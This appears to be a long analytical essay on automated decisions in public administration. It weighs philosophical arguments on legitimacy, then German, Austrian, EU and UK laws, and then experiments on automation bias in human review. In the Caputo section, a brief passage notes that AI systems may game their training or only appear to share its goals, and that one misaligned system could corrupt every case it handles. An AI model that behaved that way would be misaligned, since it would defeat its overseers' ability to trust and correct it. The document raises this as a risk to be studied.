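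The economist Bryan Caplan attacks the acceptability requirement in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006). He replies that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and suspects that Estlund's requirement comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Estlund had already explained in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that some people can legitimately be in charge, but not on the ground that they know best. Caplan's suspicion has some merit, since much depends on who draws up the list of disqualified views, and Viehoff notes that critics doubt there is a principled way to do it.

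For software that applies a statute, the more promising premise to challenge is Estlund's claim that someone reasonable will always doubt the expertise. Estlund was thinking mainly of knowledge about what the laws should be. If the question is only whether a program correctly compares incomes with a ceiling of €1,200, and anyone can inspect the test, reasonable people have little to doubt. Estlund's objection becomes weaker the closer a decision is to a fact that people can check.

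Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses the philosopher Jason Brennan's reply to this argument, which is that incompetence can be enough to take away someone's power over others even if expertise is not enough to grant it. If he is right, output requirements are better at disqualifying deciders than at appointing them. An office whose officials get a third of claims wrong should probably stop deciding claims that way, but the error rate doesn't determine who should take over.

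### Who may hold the power

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) apply a similar objection to automated decisions. They borrow the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who holds a power, how they use it and what they use it for.

1. Power over people is legitimate only if there is a good answer to why this party, and not another, may hold it.
2. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency are standards for how someone uses power.
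3. Meeting those standards does not establish who may hold it.

So a company or agency can run an accurate and fair system without having any right to run it.

Stone and Mittelstadt support the third premise with the example of a friend who spends impulsively and likes risky bets. You may be a much better investor, but this doesn't entitle you to manage your friend's finances. They also point out that apartheid South Africa was right to enforce its law against murder and was still an illegitimate regime.

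A follower of Raz would reject this premise, and has a fair reply to the example about the friend. Raz's later version of the theory applies only where acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself, and one's own finances are a standard case of something people should decide for themselves. Whether a claimant's income is below the ceiling is different, because somebody else decides it under any arrangement. But Stone and Mittelstadt also ask why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may set someone's bail. Even if Joe were more accurate, it is hard to believe that he could simply take over, and it is difficult to explain why using Raz's theory without appealing to Smith's office.

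Stone and Mittelstadt consider what could entitle someone to run an automated system. They think consent rarely works, because people often don't know about the system, can't understand it or have no reasonable alternative. Appealing only to reasons that every reasonable person accepts works for constitutional basics, but it doesn't settle details such as how to trade one kind of error against another. They are most hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over who gets the power and what its limits are.

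This does not require a human to decide each case, or the public to make technical choices. Parliament lets insurers set premiums within legal limits, and Stone and Mittelstadt propose the same approach for automated systems. They accept that an organisation with a legitimate power may not need new authorisation when it automates, but it does if the power changes or passes partly to someone else, such as a software developer whose choices begin to affect who goes to jail. Their argument therefore allows a great deal of automation, as long as accuracy is not treated as authority to decide.

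Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, test the same intuition with a thought experiment. A company's chief executive has better moral and economic principles than the government and builds them into software, which the administration buys without understanding. Everyone ends up better off than if the company had followed the government's specifications. Loi and Spielkamp consider this a benign technocracy and no longer self-government. Someone who values democracy only for its results would have no reason to object, so a reader's reaction mostly shows whether they think self-government is valuable in itself. Separately, Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good performance does not guarantee that people would put up with such a system.

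### Checking substance instead of procedure

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, explains why the law relies so heavily on procedure. Since Congress created the first modern federal regulator in 1887, American agencies have needed expertise that courts, legislators and the public cannot easily follow. Overseers could not check whether an expert's decision was right, so they required records, reasons and disclosure instead. These requirements have accumulated. A recent revision that changed one number in the air quality standard for fine particles took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble.

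Caputo argues that much of this procedure substitutes for directly checking whether officials pursue the right aims for the right reasons, which is impossible with human minds, and that AI may make such checks possible. Developers can train a system towards specified goals, researchers can examine its internal workings, and other AI systems could review every decision instead of a sample. On this view, to the extent that these methods prove reliable, the law could drop procedures that exist only as substitutes for direct checks.

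The second premise is the doubtful one, and Caputo calls this part of the proposal speculative. Systems may learn to game their training or only appear to share its goals, and current methods give limited insight into large models. The comparison with officials also leaves out scale. A system with the wrong goal could spoil every claims file, whereas an examiner with a private agenda spoils only the files they handle. By Caputo's test, the proposal fails unless the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what it covers.

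Even if everything goes well, Caputo would keep procedures that let people take part, force officials to deliberate and give decisions public legitimacy. Caputo also warns of *value laundering*, where an agency hides a political choice inside a technical system. Agencies would have to record how they chose the weights, the tolerable error rates and the trade-offs. This matters because training a system to follow a statute requires somebody to have settled what the statute is for, and a law meant to help the poor, prevent fraud and save money does not determine how much of one aim to give up for another.

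### Responsibility for what one can check

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) also make verification central, but for a different reason. They argue that a democratic bureaucracy must be able to trace responsibility for everything it does to someone who answers to elected officials. Software cannot fill that role, because accountability works on people through their concern for their freedom, income and rank, whereas an operator can edit or delete whatever makes a system respond to penalties. A person also cannot deserve credit or blame for an output unless humans can verify, at least within a range of certainty set in advance, whether it is right or wrong. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that an office should use AI only where people can check its outputs and particular people answer for them.

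Schmitz and Bryson use the term *ethics sink* for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat the system as a moral agent. On their account, a responsible person needs both room to decide and something to lose, and the operator in one of Elish's moral crumple zones has something to lose but no room to decide.

A defender of full substitution could argue that not every decision needs a responsible person, provided that errors are rare and the office compensates the victims. Schmitz and Bryson would answer that holding people responsible is also how an organisation improves. Compensation could also prompt some improvement if it cost enough to get the attention of whoever runs the office.

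The harder problem is what counts as verification. Schmitz and Bryson say that nobody needs to understand the system's mechanism. If the system highlights the points on which two documents disagree, a person can read both and check whether the system is right. They think such checks are always feasible in a bureaucracy as long as people can still read the laws and decisions. That seems too optimistic. An official can read a refusal letter and still not know whether the refusal is correct, and when a system predicts that someone will reoffend, nobody can verify the prediction on the day it is made.

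Checking a sample helps with part of this. If an official checks 400 random decisions and finds eight errors, the year's error rate is probably between 1 and 4 percent. The official can then reasonably answer for the decision to keep using the system, but still can't say whether a particular refusal outside the sample was right. To cover those cases, Caputo would have AI review every decision. On Schmitz and Bryson's view, this helps only if people can verify the reviewing AI.

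They add that officials with differing moral outlooks correct one another, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle, which makes the state more stable and harder to misuse. No accuracy test would measure this benefit. If a new government orders a benefits office to refuse members of some minority, a few of its 200 officials may object or leak the order, whereas software could carry it out the same day. Replacing nearly all of the officials could greatly weaken this protection, even though replacing any one of them might not weaken it at all.

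### Right answers and choices between values

Where a question has a right answer that people can check, such as whether an income was below the ceiling, none of these arguments requires an official to sign each decision. Huq's argument is strongest for such questions, and Estlund's is weakest. A legislature can meet Stone and Mittelstadt's demand by authorising the system and setting its limits. But an error limit alone is not enough for them, or for Schmitz and Bryson. Somebody with the right to adopt the system must do so, and somebody must be able to correct it and answer for it. So even here, verified outputs only partly replace accountable deciders, who are still needed for the system as a whole, though not for each case.

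Accuracy matters much less when the decision is a choice between values. Even if moral questions have correct answers, and some people or machines are better at finding them, Viehoff argues that others would struggle to identify these experts, and Estlund argues that others could reasonably doubt them. Huq excludes such decisions partly on the grounds that machines cannot make them effectively. That reason is weaker now that language models regularly give considered answers to moral questions. The better reason to exclude these decisions is that giving a good answer does not entitle anyone to impose it.

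A human doesn't have to make every decision that involves values. Once legislators have decided how to balance wrongful refusals against wrongful payments, software can apply that balance to every claim. An official with the authority to choose must decide what legislators left open, such as whether a particular family's hardship justifies waiving a repayment.

Many real decisions combine both kinds of question. Suppose a court uses software to score how likely defendants are to offend before trial, and lowering the detention threshold would prevent 20 offences a year but jail 80 more people who would not have offended. Researchers can test how well the score predicts offending, but no test can determine whether preventing the 20 offences justifies the 80 detentions. If nobody with the authority to make that choice has made it, the developer has in effect made it by setting the default threshold.

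## Laws that permit or forbid decisions without a human

Legislatures that let software decide alone have mostly begun with decisions that involve no discretion, such as fee notices or routine tax assessments. Some newer laws go further. They differ in what they require of the outputs in return, and one requires little more than that a human be available afterwards.

### Germany's bar on automated discretion

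Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act dates from 2017. As worded in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, it allows an authority to issue an administrative act (a binding decision in an individual case) entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a *margin of appreciation*. An authority has discretion when it can choose what to do once a case meets the statutory conditions. It has a margin of appreciation when courts largely accept its own assessment of whether the case meets them, as they do with examination grades.

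If a legal provision allowed it, an office could automate refusals based on an income ceiling of €1,200, but not decisions about waiving a repayment for hardship. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, a chapter in a comparative study of automated administration, explain that requiring a legal provision leaves the choice of suitable procedures to the legislature rather than the administration. They report that the legislature has so far chosen few, such as broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration, and that authorities have barely used full automation.

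Section 35a sets no error limit and requires no testing. It does exclude decisions that involve discretion or a margin of appreciation, where German courts limit their review, so software may make only decisions that a court can check completely. The section therefore depends on the outputs being verifiable, but it does not require anyone to verify them before the decision takes effect.

The limit in section 35a is unclear where statutes use vague terms, such as "prevailing public interest", whose application the courts review in full. A decision under such a term involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation, so the section's wording would allow software to make it. Some scholars want to read the section more narrowly because they think an algorithm cannot weigh public interests. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer reply that nothing in the section's legislative history supports this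 narrower reading. The scholars' technical argument has also weakened, since language models can now weigh competing interests in writing, although most German authorities that automate decisions still use programs with fixed rules.

Other cases are borderline because the statute grants discretion but the facts leave only one lawful decision. Automation may then be permissible. It may also be permissible where internal guidelines tell officials how to use their discretion. If a guideline says to waive every repayment below €50, software can apply it as well as a clerk can. Software is less suitable for unusual cases that the guideline's author did not foresee, because a clerk can notice that a case is unusual and depart from the guideline.

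According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, scholars tend to think that an automated decision without the necessary legal basis is unlawful but not void. They also treat the breach as an error of form, and German courts do not annul a decision for such an error if it clearly made no difference to the result. A correct output can therefore excuse, after the fact, the lack of an authorised decider, although the statute does not allow that exchange in advance. If the decision required discretion, the error is also one of substance, and the decision may be void.

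When the legislature introduced section 35a, it also required offices to consider facts that a person reports and that the automatic procedure would miss. If a claimant writes that last month's income included a one-off payment for a stolen bicycle, the office cannot ignore this just because the form has no field for it. In practice somebody or something has to read the letter, and when the duty took effect in 2017, this was usually an official.

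### Tax returns and the risk filter

Section 35a was a by-product of a 2016 law that modernised tax assessment. Germany keeps its general, tax and social procedure codes broadly parallel, so the legislature added provisions on automation to all three. Under section 155(4) of the Tax Code, tax offices may issue and correct assessments entirely automatically, using the information they hold and the taxpayer's declarations, unless there is reason for an official to handle the case.

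Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe three ways a tax return can reach an official. A risk management system may flag it as anomalous, using criteria the tax authorities keep secret. An official may pick it out in a random check. Or the taxpayer may use a special section of the return to ask for a human.

These routes complement one another. Suppose an office receives 100,000 returns and the filter flags 8,000. Because the filter selects unusual returns, the errors in those 8,000 are a poor guide to errors in the rest. If officials also check 1,000 of the other 92,000 at random and find 15 errors, the office can estimate that the filter missed roughly 1,400 errors and adjust it. The taxpayer's request helps people who know their circumstances are odd, a case neither method handles well. But it depends on the taxpayer knowing this in time, and the people who most need help with a tax return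 may be the least likely to find the right section.

The Tax Code therefore replaces a human decision on every return with human decisions on selected returns. It does not specify how many errors among the others would be too many, so an office could find its 1,400 errors and continue as before. This is still much better than having an official sign everything, because officials spend their time on cases where they might change the outcome, and the random checks measure the error rate.

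Section 31a of the social code, which covers social benefits, is like the Tax Code in permitting full automation where there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Its text does not mention discretion, so a benefits office may have more room to automate than section 35a would give it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think such wording adapts more easily to technical progress. It also leaves the office more room to judge what counts as a reason, whereas section 35a sets one rule for all offices.

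### Bavaria drops the limit

Seven German states have copied section 35a. Article 5(2) of Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 has none of section 35a's restrictions, so it does not exclude discretionary decisions or require a separate provision for each type of procedure. Authorities must instead regularly check their decision-making algorithms for "appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness". They must also offer advice, information and hearings by non-digital means, with contact details that people can easily find.

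This is formally the clearest example of substitution in German law, because the legislature relaxed a rule about the decider and introduced checks on the algorithm, but the checks are weak. The three criteria don't include accuracy or legality, though "objectivity" may cover some of both, and cost-effectiveness concerns the administration's budget more than the claimant. As Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe it, the provision doesn't specify how often the checks must happen, set an error limit or require an outside examiner. An office could probably claim to comply if it checked its software every three years and found it cost-effective and reasonably objective.

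A later bill in the Bavarian state parliament would amend the general procedure act to permit fully automated procedures and the use of AI, subject to other rules. These include EU law and the constitutional requirement of democratic legitimation, which a state legislature cannot remove. The Digital Act may therefore allow less than its wording suggests, especially for discretionary decisions by systems that nobody can instruct.

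The federal government has been more cautious about migration. The interior ministry's draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), would let authorities use software to compare an asylum seeker's statements with public information on the internet. They could do this only if they had reasonable grounds to doubt a statement that matters to the decision, and they would always have to assess the results manually. The draft also requires authorities to prevent discriminatory algorithms, which adds a requirement on outputs but leaves the whole decision with officials.

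### Austria lifts the human approval

Austria recently made the exchange more deliberately than any of the German laws did. Its General Administrative Procedure Act required a human official to approve every written decision, even when a machine produced decisions in bulk. On 23 September 2026 the Nationalrat, the lower house of parliament, voted to lift this requirement for fully automated decisions (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). The ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS voted in favour, and the FPÖ and the Greens voted against (Cornelißen, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, 2026). The upper house, the Bundesrat, approved the law on 8 October (APA-OTS, *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026).

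The bill, which began as a ministry draft in March, has therefore passed both houses and takes effect at the end of the day it is promulgated. Even then, an authority can use the software only for types of case that a legal provision, normally a regulation, has named. The responsible state secretary, Alexander Pröll, gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples.

An ordinary law was enough because the Austrian constitution demands less of the decider than the German one does. Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to the March draft, summarise a 1987 Constitutional Court ruling on what were then called computer decisions. Under that ruling, a decision must be attributable to an authority and recognisable as machine-made, and the authority must have a "determining influence" on how the machine produces it. The decision needs no signature or recognisable official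 behind it, and it need not originate in the mind of a particular person. In 1980 the Court had accepted that a decision could be traced to the authority's will if the competent official approved either the printout or a program that left the staff operating it no room to decide.

The government's bill, Parlament Österreich's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, makes full automation lawful only if technical and organisational measures secure that influence. It sets four minimum conditions:

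1. The authority can sufficiently trace how the system works.
2. A competent authority, or one above it, has carried out and documented a test phase before use.
3. The authority can intervene in the process.
4. Continuing checks ensure that the decisions are lawful.

The type of case must also be suitable for full automation, given the facts, the legal questions and the state of technology. Each decision must carry an official electronic signature and a notice that it is fully automated, and the authority must list the automated types of case on its website.

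Unlike section 35a, the Austrian scheme does not exclude discretionary decisions. According to the notes to the March draft, an authority can often settle in advance how it will use its discretion, for example by regulation or internal order, and programmers can build typical groups of cases into the software. Officials would then exercise discretion once for many cases. This is sensible for recurring choices, such as which late applications to accept, but fits poorly where the legislature granted discretion because it could not foresee the cases.

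According to the notes, an official's approval is enough to make a rule-based program's decisions the authority's own. For a machine-learning system, the authority must also be able to trace the training data, and the test phase must show that the results follow only from the law, do not discriminate and match what the authority wants.

The system also should not normally keep changing how it reaches its results while in use. If the law changes, the authority must adapt the system, have an official approve it again and run another test phase. This partly addresses the concern that software trained on an old income ceiling would continue to apply it, but it causes a delay each time parliament amends the statute.

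But the traceability condition is weaker than it sounds. According to the notes, learning systems must be able to meet it, because using them would otherwise be practically impossible. The authority needs only enough information to make a well-founded forecast of the system's results, given the current state of explainability. Software that refused everyone from three postcodes without checking their income might meet that standard, because its refusals would be easy to forecast.

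### The Austrian right to start again

Anyone who receives an automated decision in Austria can object within two weeks, and the objection alone voids it. According to the notes, the person need not give reasons or claim that anything was wrong. A human must then make the new decision. The authority and its superior can also change or withdraw an automated decision on their own initiative within two months, but they must preserve acquired rights as far as possible, and a human must make any replacement decision.

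So anyone who asks in time can have a human decide. This is a much stronger right than an ordinary appeal, where the decision usually stands until the person shows that it is wrong. It could hurt people who receive part of what they asked for. If someone is granted a subsidy of €300 but thinks €400 is due, objecting would void the €300, and they would have to wait for an official to decide again.

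If no legal provision names the type of case, an automated decision does not legally come into existence. If a provision does name it but the authority skipped the test phase, the decision is unlawful but still valid, so a person who does nothing remains bound by it. A person who objects gets rid of the decision whether or not the authority tested anything, and a court will then normally see only the official's new decision. Individual cases may therefore rarely lead a court to examine whether the testing was adequate, and higher authorities would have to check this through supervision.

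The final text, the June bill, gives people weaker safeguards than the March draft did. The draft would have let a person refuse automation at the start of the proceedings, and would have given the authorities three or six months, depending on the variant, to correct a decision on their own initiative. The June bill does not let people refuse in advance and allows two months for correction. It also lets an authority choose suitable types of case itself if the ministry above it has issued no regulation. The shorter correction period gives people certainty sooner, but it leaves less time for continuing checks to find a pattern of errors while the errors are still easy to correct.

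The bill's critics disagreed about whether a human must approve each decision. ÖRAK, the Austrian bar, accepted that this was unnecessary but insisted that a human bear final responsibility, where the draft named only "the authority". epicenter.works, a digital rights group, opposed issuing decisions that nobody has approved in its open letter *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026). In a supplement, the group added that opacity and bias are inherent in the technology and that choosing another supplier would not remove them.

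Klagsverband (2026), an association that supports victims of discrimination, focused on the outputs and asked for continuing checks for discrimination at fixed intervals, possibly using statistical measures of fairness. The June bill requires checks of legality, which should include discrimination, but it specifies neither a measure nor an interval. That omission matters more in Austria than it would under section 35a, because the Austrian law relies on checks to justify removing the official from the decision.

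### When the score is the decision

All of these laws have to fit within Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds companies as well as authorities. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

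The Austrian notes point out that the text does not clearly extend this minimum to decisions authorised by national law. Austria provides for human involvement anyway, through the objection. Parlament Österreich's *Vorblatt und WFA*, the government's impact statement on the bill, states that the requirements of Article 22 are met. It defers the assessment of data protection risks at least until an authority selects a type of case, because the risks depend on which data the system processes.

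Article 22 makes no exception for accurate systems. A lender needs a contract, consent or a law whether its software wrongly refuses one applicant in a thousand or one in ten. The regulation's preamble calls for sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors, but these additional safeguards cannot replace the human whom the person may ask for.

The weak point in Article 22 is the word "solely", because a company could have an employee confirm every output and argue that a human had decided. European data protection authorities have long held that the review must be more than a token gesture, done by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

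A bank refused someone a loan based on SCHUFA's score, which estimates how likely a person is to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would have owed no explanation if it had not made a decision.

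The test in the SCHUFA ruling is how much the software influences the decision, not who signs it. In a benefits office, a software recommendation might therefore count as the decision if the official who signs it nearly always follows the software. The case concerned a private agency supplying scores to other companies, so courts might not treat an authority's internal recommendation the same way. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that German administrative law places few restrictions on software that only assists officials. An office that may not automate a discretionary decision can therefore still buy software that recommends one, but the SCHUFA ruling makes it riskier for the office to have an official merely sign what the software recommends.

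Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer praise the intention but cite a commentator who thinks the ruling weakens protection, because strong influence is vague and hard to prove, whereas human participation can be established objectively. The criticism has some force. If one loan officer follows the score in 990 of 1,000 cases and another in 800, the Court gave no threshold for distinguishing them, and a rejected applicant has no access to either number.

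A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the officer is passive. If the score is right 99 percent of the time, a careful officer who investigates every case will agree with it about that often. A better indicator would be what the officer does when the file contains evidence against the score. Even so, the older test was worse, because a company could satisfy it with an employee who never read the file.

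A later case, decided in 2025, concerned the right to an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian branch had assessed a woman's creditworthiness, and a mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing about €10 a month. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The requirement that a decision come with an intelligible explanation is a requirement on the output, and it applies in addition to the right to have a human involved.

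### Oversight and accuracy in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems before they reach the market and how organisations use them. Its main duties concern *high-risk* systems, such as those public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits and those that assess creditworthiness. Article 14 deals with human oversight and Article 15 with accuracy.

Article 14 requires the *provider*, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

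- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

The *deployer*, for example the benefits office, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, but it does not require an official to approve each decision. An office could comply with a well-equipped team that watches the system and can reverse its decisions. The exception is remote biometric identification, for which the Act kept the draft's requirement of confirmation by two people. Even there, EU or national lawmakers can drop the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

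Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider's instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act does not define "appropriate" with a number, so if the benefits office buys a system with a declared accuracy of 94 percent, it must still work out whether that is good enough for refusing people money.

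A high-risk system must meet both articles. A provider cannot omit the override because the system is 99.9 percent accurate, or sell an inaccurate system by arguing that a trained official will catch the mistakes. Article 14 does allow a limited exchange, because the oversight measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. If better testing shows that a system is less risky, lighter oversight may be enough, but some oversight is still required.

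The Act also allows the opposite exchange, in which keeping a human decider relaxes the requirements on the output. A system for one of the listed uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Articles 14 and 15 then do not apply. This exemption is reasonable for software that sorts letters by subject, but it gives providers a motive to describe influential recommendations as preparation. The Act limits the exemption by treating any system for a listed use as high-risk if it profiles people, as software that evaluates claimants' finances usually does.

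Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most listed uses, including benefits and credit, the provider does this itself by examining its own quality management and technical documentation. An independent body must assess some biometric systems, as well as many products, such as medical devices, whose own safety laws already require independent assessment. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

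For a benefits system, therefore, "verified outputs" means mainly that the developer has verified them. Authorities can later demand the documentation and impose fines, and a developer who expects this has good reason to be careful. But anyone who proposed removing the official because the software bears a CE mark would be relying largely on the seller's word. The mark also doesn't authorise an automated decision, which still needs an exception under Article 22 GDPR and, in Germany, a provision permitting full automation.

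The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards for providers were late. Under the proposal, the duties would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and by 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original date stands wherever the postponement does not apply. The 2024 text also gives systems already in use by public authorities until August 2030 to comply. Article 22 GDPR has applied since 2018 and does not depend on these dates.

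### Britain moves the human to the end

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that law with Articles 22A to 22D, which reverse the default. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by automated means alone if they have an ordinary legal basis for using the data. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

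The older restriction survives mainly for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation that bases a decision on such data needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a decision that is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A British lender can therefore refuse a loan automatically on the basis of income and payment history without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, but it would have to satisfy the conditions for sensitive data if it used medical records.

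The new text also defines a decision as solely automated if there is no *meaningful human involvement* in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This addresses the same problem as the SCHUFA ruling, but gives companies little guidance on how much checking is enough. The government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. Such regulations could make the test more certain, but ministers could also use them to lower the standard without a new act of parliament.

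British law requires much less of the system than Austrian law does. Articles 22A to 22D require no test phase or continuing check of the results, and set no standard of accuracy. Other law still applies, including the duty to keep personal data accurate, the ban on discrimination and, for public bodies, judicial review. But the 2025 Act did not tighten any of these in return for relaxing the rule about the decider. Previously a human had to take part before the decision, whereas now the affected person can call on one afterwards. This isn't substitution in the strict sense, because the Act relaxes one requirement about the decider in return for another.

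Human review after a decision is also weaker in Britain than in Austria. In Austria, an objection voids the decision at once, and an official must make a new one. The British provisions leave the decision in force during review, so a person who wrongly loses a payment might still be without it two months later. The reviewer may also start from the software's answer.

### The exchange in each law

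The rules differ mostly in when a human must be available and in how closely anyone has to check the outputs.

| Law | What it requires of the decider | What it requires of the output | Can one replace the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 35a, German Administrative Procedure Act | A human, unless a legal provision permits full automation | Only one lawful answer, which a court can check in full; no testing | No; better results do not open discretionary decisions to software |
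| Section 155(4), German Tax Code | An official for flagged, randomly chosen and requested cases | Assessment according to tax law; no error limit | Partly; filters and samples replace a human on every return |
| Article 5(2), Bavarian Digital Act | Human advice and hearings on request | Regular checks for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness | Largely, within constitutional and EU limits |
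| Section 18a, Austrian General Administrative Procedure Act | An authority with determining influence; a human after any timely objection | Documented test phase and continuing checks of legality | Yes before the decision, no after an objection |
| Article 22 GDPR | A human, unless contract, consent or law permits automation; usually a human on request even then | Safeguards and an explanation; no accuracy threshold | No |
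| Articles 14 and 15, EU AI Act | Competent overseers who can override and stop the system | Appropriate, declared accuracy and consistent performance | Only in degree; lower risk can justify lighter oversight |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Human intervention on request; stricter rules for sensitive data | Nothing new | No; a later human replaces an earlier one |

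## Experiments on people who check AI decisions

Laws that keep a human available mostly assume that someone with the power to change a decision will tend to improve it. Researchers can test that assumption by giving people a task with known answers, showing some of them a system's output, and counting how many answers each group gets right. These experiments measure only how much a reviewer improves decisions. A reviewer who doesn't improve them might still be necessary because a constitution requires an appointed official.

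The conclusion depends on which accuracy rates are compared. Suppose officials working alone get 90 percent of claims right, the software alone gets 96 percent, and officials who see the software's recommendations get 94 percent. The software has helped the officials, but an office deciding whether to keep requiring their signatures should compare 94 with 96. If it handles 100,000 claims a year, requiring signatures means 2,000 fewer correct decisions.

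### People and AI, together and alone

The broadest evidence on language models and other generative AI comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. They built AI agents that find, read and combine published experiments on people working with such systems. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. To compare results measured on different scales, they use *Hedges' g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53, which means the average person with AI did better than roughly 70 percent of the people without. But in the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

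*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis by the same team, covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, largely with older kinds of AI. It found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better of people alone or AI alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one generation of software.

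These averages are a poor guide to any particular office because results vary enormously between experiments. The baseline is also a bit harsh, since researchers choose the better performer after seeing how both did. In the 2026 analysis, the agents may have misread some papers, and the team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many probably tested models that are now well behind the best.

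Better models may not close the gap. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when the people were better at the task than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. One of the included experiments shows the contrast, using the same set-up for several tasks and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 55 percent right alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. People classifying birds got 81 percent right alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

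This is a problem for human oversight, because an office has most reason to buy software that outperforms its staff, and that is when a reviewer tends to make the results worse. The kind of task matters too. The loss reported in 2024 came from decisions between fixed options, such as granting or refusing a claim. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

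### Following wrong advice

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause, using a definition from earlier work in psychology. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system did not detect it, as when an official overlooks a forged payslip that the software did not flag. In a *commission error*, the person follows a wrong recommendation, as when an official refuses a claim because the software wrongly flagged a genuine payslip.

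The clearest estimate in medicine comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists handled the wrong suggestions much better than the others did, but they still got most of those cases wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent for inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3 to 24.8 percent for moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for very experienced ones.

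A study of knee scans gives a more encouraging picture. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians to diagnose ruptures of a knee ligament in 200 patients, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent. The study's best-known number sounds less encouraging, because automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors that remained. An error counted as automation bias if the clinician had diagnosed the patient correctly alone but got it wrong after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis.

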